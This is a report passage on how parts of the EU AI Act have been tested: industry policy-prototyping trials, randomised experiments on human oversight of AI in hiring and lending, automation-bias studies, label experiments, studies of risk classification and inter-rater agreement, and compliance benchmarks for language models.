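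A trial can also follow companies past the drafting stage. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) tracks three actions from a workshop on complying with the adopted Act, all carried out within eight weeks. Logging the system's activity fitted the developers' own priorities. People were already told that they were interacting with AI, so that requirement meant documenting the practice and probably changed little. Technical documentation was an additional burden. The researchers picked these actions to illustrate the contrast, so the three cases don't show how common each outcome is. Still, the complaint about documentation is stronger evidence than the one in Open Loop's forum, because it follows an attempt to do the work.

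The EU's own early trial was broader, with more than 350 stakeholders taking part. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, published ethics guidelines with a draft checklist for trustworthy AI. It then invited organisations to try the checklist and give feedback through a survey and, in some cases, interviews. The group published a revised version in July 2020 as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Because the checklist was for voluntary self-assessment, the pilot could reveal confusing questions but not whether a regulator would accept the answers.

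Workshops like those of Ooms and colleagues would be hard to run with hundreds of companies, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues doubt that the format can scale. A sensible compromise would be to survey many companies, then have a few that disagree each document the same system. Comparing the documents would show whether the disagreement had any effect in practice.

### Open Loop's later programmes

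Open Loop followed the 2022 forum with narrower reports. In April 2023 it published one proposing a different classification of the parties in the AI Act and another on sandboxes. In June it published a "deep dive" on risk management and transparency. The report recommended a modular approach to instructions for interpreting an AI system's outputs, with several options for documenting how developers built the system. This addressed the companies' confusion more concretely than a general request for guidance, but the evidence was still the participating companies' views on clarity and feasibility.

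Open Loop launched its first US programme in late 2023. According to Open Loop, the participating companies tried out the AI Risk Management Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and later its companion profile for generative AI. The programme also gathered evidence on companies' existing practices and gave NIST feedback. Because NIST's framework is voluntary, companies are free to ignore it outside the trial too, so the lack of a penalty matters less here than when testing a draft law. The results are a poorer guide to what would happen if a legislature made the framework compulsory.

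Other programmes have covered a range of rules and guidance, though not all of them tested a draft law. A 2021 programme in Mexico developed a framework and a practical playbook for making AI systems transparent and explainable. Paired programmes in Brazil and Uruguay, launched in September 2022, dealt with privacy-protecting technologies. India's first programme, in January 2023, worked on human-centred AI, and a second began in July 2025 on anonymising personal data under the country's data-protection law. A UK programme launched in September 2024 looked at competition between the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Some of these programmes helped companies adopt a technology or collected views on a market, which may be useful to a regulator but doesn't test whether a rule works.

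### What reached the final AI Act

Open Loop says that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations, and lists clearer definitions, guidance on implementation, duties tailored to the level of risk, and sandboxes. The last two were already in the draft it tested, the Commission's 2021 proposal, which placed stricter duties on high-risk systems and provided for sandboxes in Article 53. The trial may have encouraged some of the changes that lawmakers later made to the details.

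The table compares the 2021 draft with the Act as adopted in 2024. The last column is a judgement about how likely it is that the trial made a difference.

| Subject | 2021 draft | Companies' concern in 2022 | Final Act | Influence of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | "Free of errors and complete" | Impossible to achieve | The same words, but "to the best extent possible" | Probably small, since Parliament had already drafted similar wording |
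| Name of the party using a system | "User" | Sounds like the patient or other affected person | "Deployer" | Possible, but no direct evidence |
| Customers who help build a system | Provider's duties pass to a user that substantially modifies it | Roles overlap in practice | Much the same rule, with more on suppliers | Probably small, since Parliament was already working on it |
| Technical documentation | Long list of contents | Unclear level of detail, no template | Simplified form for small companies | Possible, but many could have asked for it |
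| Guidance | Few specifics | No agreed methods or measures | Commission must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements | Possible, for the same reason |

The law's change from "user" to "deployer" improved the wording but didn't resolve the underlying problem. Parliament used the new term in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023. The term removes the confusion with patients and job applicants, but the definition hardly changed. A deployer is still a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, and a company can still be both a provider and a deployer.

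The rule on customers who change a system also survived. Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, changes its intended purpose or puts its own brand on it. The final Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with component suppliers covering the information the provider needs to comply, which helps with the complaint about pre-trained models. But when Open Loop reported in 2022, a Parliament committee had already proposed amendments on how responsibilities might shift between parties.

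Academic critics had also seen the problem. In March 2022, three months before the forum opened, Edwards analysed the draft in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) and objected that it treated AI too much like a finished product, when in reality many parties handle it. Open Loop didn't discover the problem, but it added evidence that companies recognised it in their own work, which could have made the argument more persuasive to lawmakers.

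*Article 14*, as reproduced by the European Commission, still requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. A separate article of the final Act requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly makes the distinction between operating a system and overseeing it, but it doesn't give operators and overseers the separate kinds of explanation that Andrade and Zarra wanted.

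Open Loop had access to the people writing the law. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, gave the keynote at the programme's opening event. Eva Maydell, who led the work in Parliament's industry committee, was among the observers. The trial could plausibly have influenced the law, especially on guidance and templates, where it gave lawmakers specific examples of what companies didn't understand. Proving this would take something like an amendment whose official justification cites the trial. A resemblance between a recommendation and the final law is weak evidence, because so many other people were asking for the same thing.

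Promising guidance also helped companies less than providing it would have. Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts after the AI Act was adopted and, in *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, still called for standards, tools and processes to bring legal and technical practice closer together.

### Who paid and who took part

Meta supported Open Loop and co-designed the 2022 trial, although the AI Act would also regulate Meta's own products. Most of the participating companies were personally invited. In return for taking part, companies could attend talks with Meta's AI researchers and the team behind PyTorch, Meta's open-source machine-learning framework. Selected companies that continued to the next phase could also receive advertising credits on Meta's platforms. A small company that hopes to work with Meta has some reason not to argue for rules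 that Meta would dislike, though none of this shows that anyone answered dishonestly.

The sponsor's interests can also affect which questions participants are asked. In the scenario about the biased hiring model, a "social technology company" supplied an open-source framework, much as Meta did with PyTorch, and few participants thought that company should be responsible. Their answer is reasonable, because the bias most likely came from the data. But an organiser without a stake in the answer might have added a version in which the framework had a serious flaw that its developer knew about. One participant, Enzai, raised that possibility unprompted. The UK programme has a more direct conflict of interest, because Meta develops foundation models and was sponsoring research into competition between their developers.

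Five of the companies sold AI governance products and may not have wanted a lighter law, since stricter or more complicated rules could bring them customers. One of them, Credo AI, argued for much more specific rules about which risks to assess. The sample also included two law firms and a university, which had different interests from the companies. A breakdown of answers by type of business would have helped readers judge how much commercial interests explained the answers.

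Andrade and Zarra acknowledge several of these limits. They warn that AI companies may be biased because the Act will probably apply to them, citing *Exploring Policy Prototyping* (2021) by Gils, Vranckaert and Benichou. They add that participants may have misjudged their ability to comply, and that a sample of mostly young companies may not represent medium and large ones. Their list of limitations doesn't discuss Meta's own interest. They defend the design by saying that it aimed to get input from the companies likely to fall under the Act, and by pointing to the balanced spread of European regions. They call their recommendations tentative and ask for more research.

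That defence works for feasibility, since the companies that have to comply know most about the practical obstacles, but not for whether the law protects people. Patients, job applicants and defendants appeared in the 2022 scenarios but didn't take part in the forum, and Andrade and Zarra themselves noted that the draft's list of roles left out the person an AI system judges. A later Open Loop report on telling people when they are dealing with AI proposed notifications designed around users. A trial of the rules on hiring systems would need to go further, for example by giving rejected applicants the information the law entitles them to and seeing whether they can spot a mistake in their own case.

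## Controlled experiments on single requirements

Open Loop's companies could judge whether they understood the draft AI Act's article on human oversight, but not whether a person overseeing an AI system would catch its mistakes. A controlled experiment can measure whether they do. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a safeguard and compare the results. Since random assignment makes large groups alike, any clear difference comes from the safeguard. A firm that already uses human oversight can't make this comparison, because it never sees what would have happened without the oversight.

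Asking overseers whether they relied on the AI doesn't help much either. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment on hiring and lending. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were not measurably more likely to follow its recommendations than those who said they hadn't.

Experiments like this usually test one clause of a law. To separate the effects of ten requirements, researchers would need 1,024 groups, one for each combination, unless they assumed that the requirements don't affect one another. At 470 people per group, that is almost half a million participants. Researchers could compare the whole law with no law using only two groups, but they wouldn't learn which clause made the difference. Many duties are also harder to test because they fall on firms and take months to carry out. Human oversight is easier to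 test because one person can make a dozen decisions in a few minutes.

### How the Joint Research Centre tested oversight

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment carried out while the AI Act was still a draft. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the hiring test, applicants added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and managed 61 sums on average. For the lending test, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much to give back, which averaged 108 points.

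Every applicant did both tasks before anyone chose among them. The researchers therefore knew how the rejected applicants would have performed, which a real employer never finds out.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced their accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. These models were not necessarily fair, since a model trained without gender can still favour men indirectly if men have higher incomes.

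In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair AI and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. Both AIs gave each applicant an overall grade and showed how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told participants with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They also told everyone with an AI that they were free to ignore its recommendations.

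The choices affected participants' pay, but only by small amounts. A hiring professional earned 4 points for each sum that a chosen applicant had completed, minus a wage of 100 points. Each 100 points were worth €4.30. A banker received whatever a chosen applicant had decided to repay. On average, hiring professionals earned €6.00 and bankers earned €4.40, on top of a fee for taking part.

The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. This is useful in a study with two countries, two professions and several kinds of bias, because researchers who choose their comparisons afterwards can nearly always find one that looks significant. One registered prediction, that people would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, was wrong.

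### What the overseers did with the advice

Participants followed both AIs at about the same low rate. Even when an AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As a result, access to an AI barely improved their choices.

| | Hiring: average correct sums | Lending: average points repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
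| Applicants chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Applicants chosen with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the fair AI recommended | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Applicants the generic AI recommended | 64.8 | 119.8 |

A hiring professional would have earned about 84 cents more on average by always following the generic AI, and a banker about 43 cents more. Models in real use would probably have a smaller advantage, because the researchers trained theirs on the same applicants that the professionals later judged.

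Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when she was paired with an otherwise similar man. Italians were about 3 percentage points less likely to be chosen than similar Germans, though in the simplest analysis this difference could have been due to chance. There was clearer evidence that participants favoured applicants from their own country, who were 3.5 points more likely to get the job or loan than applicants from the other country.

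With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants still disfavoured Italians. The AI's calculations excluded nationality, but participants could still see it on the screen and act on it.

The generic AI favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, and it moved participants' choices towards both. Accounts of the gender effect differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI turned the overall bias against men into one against women. According to the detailed results in the longer report, it only reduced the overall bias against men, with a reversal among male participants. The report also contradicts itself on whether Germans or Italians responded more to the AI's preference for Germans. It is reasonable to conclude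 that the generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans, but not to rely on a particular size for the effect, which the researchers present in charts without figures.

The experiment also tested whether even an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the manager will hire the woman only if she is at least 2 points better. With an accurate AI, the manager sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without the AI, the manager might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, as participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

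The claim that human oversight "does not prevent discrimination" needs qualifying. The experiment compared people who had AI advice with people who didn't, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much of the AI's discrimination the overseers removed. They probably removed a good deal, since they ignored so much of the advice. But they ignored good and bad advice alike, which isn't what lawmakers mean by oversight.

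### What this means for Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. It also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and note that it names no other. The Commission's 2021 draft already included this wording.

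Their main worry is that providers will try to meet the duty just by telling overseers that the bias exists. The Joint Research Centre's results support this worry, although its warning was about discrimination by the AI, not automation bias. Participants who had just read that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate rated it about as fair as other participants rated the fair AI. The differences were 0.14 points on a four-point scale in hiring and 0.03 in banking, and each could easily be due to chance.

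The results also suggest that the Act's warning may address the wrong bias, at least for this kind of task. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A warning against trusting the AI too much could make such people override a fair system more often, and so let their own prejudices affect more decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar danger in the law's incentives, because a provider that wants to show compliance could design a system that constantly casts doubt on its own output. The deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences of wrong corrections.

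None of this shows that Article 14 will fail. The participants had no training in overseeing AI, whereas the Act requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. They could reject a recommendation, but they couldn't stop using the system or report it to anyone. They got no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn when the AI was right. Participants were paid for picking good performers but not for fairness, so rejecting the generic AI's advice on principle would usually lose them a few cents. A real overseer whose job is to prevent discrimination, and whose employer could be sued for it, has different incentives.

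Other differences made oversight easier in the experiment than it would be at work. Participants judged only 12 pairs, with six simple characteristics for each applicant and an explanation of every grade. They had also passed comprehension questions that 558 of the 1,512 bankers who entered the survey failed. A recruiter with hundreds of applications to read before a deadline will probably examine each recommendation less closely.

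The experiment also tested human oversight without the Act's other requirements. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and reduce it, so a provider that obeyed the law shouldn't be selling a hiring system like the generic AI. The experiment shows what could happen if the data rules failed and an untrained person was the only remaining safeguard. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't relax those rules on the assumption that a human will catch whatever bias remains.

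The 13 participants in follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A design feature won't help much if overseers expect to get in trouble for using it. The interviewees were volunteers and included no German bankers, so the interviews suggest possible explanations for the results but don't show how common each one is.

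The full report appeared around the start of 2025, after the Act was in force and too late to change the wording of Article 14. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission team behind the study, says the research should inform the standards and guidelines that will put the Act into practice.

### Whether training or better interfaces help

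Other experiments have found people far more willing to follow a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

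The opening run of correct answers probably explains part of the contrast with the Joint Research Centre's results, because it gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The hiring and banking professionals never found out whether their AI's recommendations were good. Still, people sometimes follow an AI closely in hiring too. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which participants with a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. A lawmaker who had read only one of these studies could conclude that overseers generally follow AI recommendations, or that they generally ignore them.

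The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without such evidence used experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence was much weaker. Several of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. This suggests laboratory results may overstate automation bias at work, but the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, and many still followed wrong advice.

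Training is harder to assess because few of these experiments assigned it at random. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) describes a plan for all the doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan to complete a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, gives the enrolment as 44. Each doctor then worked through six cases with optional AI advice. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. According to the medical newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

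The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to bad advice. The newsletter treats this as proof that training doesn't solve the problem, but every doctor had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Over-reliance also may not explain the whole gap between the groups. The first group had correct advice on all six cases and the second on only three, so the second group would probably have scored lower even if they had spotted and ignored every error. A third group working without AI would have separated the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice.

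*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw AI advice and could then change their minds. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. But the cadets were at least as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. The participants weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so the difference may come from who applies there rather than from what the academy teaches.

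HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% in a University of Washington hiring experiment when participants first took an implicit association test, which tries to detect unconscious prejudice from how quickly people pair words or images. This is encouraging for such a short exercise, but most of the bias remained, and an effect measured minutes after the test may fade by the following week.

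Interfaces may be easier to improve than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so required extra effort. A hiring tool that accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation for rejecting it would discourage oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that overseers explain their overrides so that others can check them for prejudice, but this could also discourage overrides. Asking for a sentence of explanation whether the overseer accepts or rejects the recommendation would avoid the imbalance, though it would take more time.

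Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* sets out a more direct test of an interface. One group of doctors sees the AI's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Researchers compare how often this group and a control group accept wrong advice. Because the same group sees both features, the trial can't show which one works. The results will also depend heavily on whether the signals are reliable, since a colour indicating high confidence in a wrong answer could make over-reliance worse.

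Regulators could use such experiments to write better guidance on Article 14. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for companies, such as whether the tool presents several alternatives instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case. A company can answer yes to both without knowing whether either feature helps. Researchers could randomly assign recruiters to work with one feature, both or neither, and count how often they reject the tool's bad advice and accept its good advice. This test would fit the EU data protection supervisor's definition of "effective" oversight, which requires a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

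Experiments could also make the article easier to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because an overseer may have agreed with the AI for good reasons. Even a pattern of decisions can be ambiguous. If a company interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. That is below the 80% threshold that some providers might use as a sign of unfairness, but interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal. Testing the company's own oversight arrangements with planted errors would provide clearer evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that this could be the gold standard but doubt that European lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A cheaper option would be to test a few common designs and let companies that use the same design in a similar setting rely on the results.

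### Labels on AI-generated content

The AI Act's labelling rules are also well suited to experiments, because researchers can show people the same image with and without a label, and can vary the label's wording, size and position. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and requires deployers to disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). A voluntary code of practice is intended to turn these duties into practical steps.

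Experiments on "AI-generated" labels need to test how people interpret the label as well as whether they notice it. The label describes how someone made an image, not whether the image is misleading, but readers may take it to mean "false". A useful experiment would therefore include accurate AI-generated content, such as a correct diagram, and check whether the label makes people wrongly doubt it.

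The effect on unlabelled content could matter even more. Suppose a news feed contains 100 images, 20 of them AI-generated, and 12 of those are labelled. Among the 88 unlabelled images, 8 are AI-generated, or about 9%, compared with 20% of the whole feed. Readers would be right to trust unlabelled images somewhat more than before. But those 8 probably include the most deceptive ones, since people who want to deceive have the least reason to comply, and readers would trust those more too. Psychologists call this extra trust in unlabelled images the implied truth effect.

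An experiment that labels every AI-generated image can't show whether labelling only some of them makes people more likely to believe the rest. Researchers would need at least three groups, which see labels on none, all or some of the AI-generated images. They could then compare how much people believe the unlabelled fakes. If belief is much higher in the partly labelled group than in the group that sees no labels, a better-designed label won't fix the problem, and regulators would do more good by improving detection of unmarked content or by telling the public that a missing label proves nothing.

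## Applying a draft law to real AI systems on paper

A company has to decide whether Article 50 covers its system before it can label its AI-generated images, and an employer has to know whether its hiring tool is high-risk before it considers human oversight. Lawmakers can cheaply test whether a text supports these decisions by giving people the text and a description of an AI system, then asking them to classify the system.

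When several people judge the same system, their disagreement measures the rule's ambiguity. One team judging many systems can estimate how far existing products are from complying, but the estimate depends on how accurately the team interprets the text, and a team working alone can't tell whether others would read it differently.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two lawyers sort the same 100 AI systems under a draft law.

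| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not high-risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 systems, but they would agree on many even if they were guessing. Each lawyer calls 30% of the systems high-risk. By chance alone, both would say "high-risk" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and "not high-risk" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which makes 58% in total. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, removes this chance agreement and divides what is left by the most that the lawyers could have achieved beyond chance:

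κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often call anything above about 0.6 "substantial", but this is only a convention. In the example, the lawyers agreed on only 20 of the 40 systems that at least one of them called high-risk, which would alarm a company facing a fine.

The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare. If each lawyer had picked five high-risk systems with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 90 of the 100, but kappa would be about −0.05. The European Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, so a simple percentage of agreement could make the AI Act look clear even if nobody could agree on which systems were high-risk.

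Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can also give less weight to small disagreements on a scale than to opposite verdicts. None of these measures shows whether the raters are right, because two lawyers who learned the same mistaken interpretation could score a perfect 1.

### Deciding which systems are high-risk

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 business systems while the EU was still negotiating the Act. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited. It couldn't clearly classify the other 42, or 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, depending on how regulators resolved the unclear cases.

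The uncertainty varied by business area. Nine of the ten human-resources tools were high-risk, but the classification of seven of the ten accounting and finance tools was unclear. Much of this came from a few phrases. The draft covered AI that allocates "tasks" to workers, and appliedAI couldn't tell whether this included suggesting a route to a truck driver. The draft also covered AI used "on behalf of" law enforcement. Banks check for money laundering because the law requires it, not because the police hire them, so it was unclear whether their AI tools for this were covered.

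The term "safety component" was also hard to apply, which matters because AI that forms part of a product's safety equipment can be high-risk. One example was a smartphone app that predicts when a lift will break down. The app isn't part of the lift, but someone could get hurt if it fails. It was also unclear whether a system still counted as a safety component if a backup would prevent any harm.

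appliedAI expected cautious companies to treat systems whose classification was unclear as high-risk, whereas its discussions with the European institutions suggested that most would be low-risk. If that is right, the draft would have led companies to pay to meet duties that legislators never meant to impose on them. Drafters would find this very useful to know, but the evidence is appliedAI's impression from conversations rather than a count of how each side classified the systems.

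appliedAI gave each system a single label and wondered whether different people would agree, but didn't test this, so the 40% figure doesn't measure disagreement either. Some systems were unclear only because their public descriptions lacked detail, and one entry mixed up a financial company's voice recognition with an online shop's search function. The systems' developers could probably have settled some cases in a few minutes. appliedAI also developed its method with partner companies, which had an interest in showing that the draft was hard to apply.

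The draft law was also changing. appliedAI classified a tool that detects cyberattacks at an energy organisation as high-risk under the Commission's 2021 draft. In November 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Under that wording, the tool would no longer have been high-risk, even with no change to its software.

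Most companies will leave at least the first attempt at classifying an AI system to people who aren't lawyers. Hanif and colleagues turned a pre-final draft of the Act into a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a risk class, and tested whether people without legal expertise could use it to classify systems accurately. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) describes the results as early evidence that they can. But accuracy was measured against an answer key, and whoever writes the key has to interpret the same unclear phrases as the participants.

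Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built their own decision tree from the final Act and had two legal experts check it. They tested it with 78 employees at a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven employees each classified one of their own projects, such as software to detect brawls in live video from trains, while sharing their screens with at least two researchers. The other 67 worked alone while the tool recorded their clicks, then filled in a questionnaire.

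Many of the observed employees got stuck on the definition of an "AI system", near the start of the tree. "Safety component" was harder because the Act defines it differently than the EU's machinery rules do, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition could confidently give the wrong answer. The employees also struggled to decide whether their product needed an outside safety assessment under any of 20 other EU laws. Among the 67 who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine named this question.

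Some mistakes came from how the researchers had phrased the questions. When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, several employees considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. If everyone had made this mistake, they would all have agreed on the wrong answer. Employees also found it hard to classify products that were unfinished or had many possible uses, because the risk class depends on the intended purpose.

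Definitions and worked examples were the most popular help, while links to the Act's wording were the least useful. Only six of the 67 people looked up an expert's contact details, yet having an expert available got the highest rating in the questionnaire, probably because most people can manage without one but a few can't. Regulators can publish examples once for everyone, so it makes sense to start there and save their experts for cases that the examples don't settle.

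The exercise provides less evidence about accuracy. Participants brought their own systems, so the researchers couldn't check whether two people would classify the same system the same way. The questionnaire recorded opinions, not correct answers. Although researchers sometimes clarified the questions during the sessions, only half of the observed employees who gave an opinion afterwards felt confident using the tool alone. A decision tree can also hide doubt, because an unsure user can choose an answer and carry on.

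In 2026, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* applied the final Act on a much larger scale, to 628 German AI startups. The researchers couldn't classify 69 of them (11%) and judged 25.4% of the remaining 559 to be high-risk.

The two studies counted different things, so the fall in the unclear share from 40% to 11% does not show that the law became clearer. The newer study classified each startup by its riskiest product, so one clearly high-risk product could settle the result even if the startup's other products were ambiguous. Five language models also voted on each label before two people reviewed it. The final labels differed from the models' choices for 58 startups, and in 49 of those cases the models had labelled a low-risk startup high-risk. The reviewers saw the models' choice before making their own, so automation bias may have hidden further disagreement.

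The 25.4% is probably too high as well, because the researchers ignored Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in sensitive areas from the high-risk duties. The 2023 study also ignored this exemption, as the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges.

Better drafting wouldn't remove all of the remaining uncertainty. One startup sells software that predicts problems in lithium-ion batteries. It could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or a regulated product, and low-risk elsewhere. A law that regulates AI by its use has to treat the same software differently for different uses. Clearer wording would help with the meaning of "task", but the assessors needed more facts about this product. If a study puts both problems under "unclear", lawmakers can't tell how much they need to rewrite.

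### Judging whether a system complies

Once a company knows that its system is high-risk, it has to show that the system meets the requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how far people with legal training agree on whether a system does. Very little real compliance documentation is public, so the researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts for fictional systems, including tools for credit scoring and exam supervision. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act. The researchers meant a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to show a violation.

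Six people, all law students, law graduates or qualified lawyers, took part after a training session on the Act. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate but too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt about risk management in credit scoring was rated 1, 5 and 5, so a lender's decision to launch that product could depend on which of the three it hired.

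Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one. Without them, alpha would have risen to 0.786. Marino and colleagues sensibly kept both in the data. The strict rater might have been right, and removing raters because they disagree makes a rule look clearer when its wording hasn't changed.

The raters could also mark a case as difficult but rarely did, so some presumably disagreed without realising the case was hard. They disagreed most about Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 10, whose softened wording on data errors had already puzzled participants in Open Loop's trial.

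Marino and colleagues then gave the same task to ten language models. They compared each model's ratings with the median human rating, using a version of kappa in which a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.863 and came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.624 and gave over half of the excerpts a more lenient rating than the median.

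Gemini's score is better than the humans' agreement with one another partly because it was measured against the median of three ratings. The median is easier to match than any one person's rating because it removes much of the effect of a single strict or lenient person. Still, these were 2025 models, and newer ones are considerably stronger. A parliament could already use language models to compare several versions of a clause across thousands of fictional cases, which would be too expensive with lawyers. People would then need to check the cases where the wording changed the verdict, because a model that imitates lawyers will also copy their shared mistakes. Marino and colleagues warn that companies could also learn to write documentation that the model rates favorably.

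Even if every reader agrees about a company's documents, the documents can confirm only that the company has a risk-management process, not that the process catches serious risks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's high-risk rules into 87 separate requirements and sorts them by type. Only 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, such as biased data. Another 40 require companies to set up a process or technical capability, and 20 require documents or information. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, are about process.

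Four raters sorted the requirements, with an agreement of 0.69 (Fleiss' kappa). This probably overstates how consistently other people would sort them. All four raters were AI specialists at the same institution, and they had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements in the final set, discussing their differences and revising their instructions until they agreed well enough. Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, on whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, and for one pair of raters it was only 0.46. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues caution that this agreement shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that they apply them correctly. The raters were also sorting duties by type, which should be easier than deciding whether a product fulfils them.

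### Grading AI models against the Act

In 2023, a Stanford team led by Rishi Bommasani graded the providers of foundation models against the European Parliament's version of the draft AI Act. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) report in *COMPL-AI Framework* that the team concluded no current model fully complied. They also criticise the assessment as high-level and qualitative, and say it didn't turn the legal duties into technical tests.

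They tried to fill that gap by collecting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, translating these into technical properties such as robustness, and choosing existing benchmarks to measure them. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite and reports that none of the 12 language models tested was fully compliant. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models did poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

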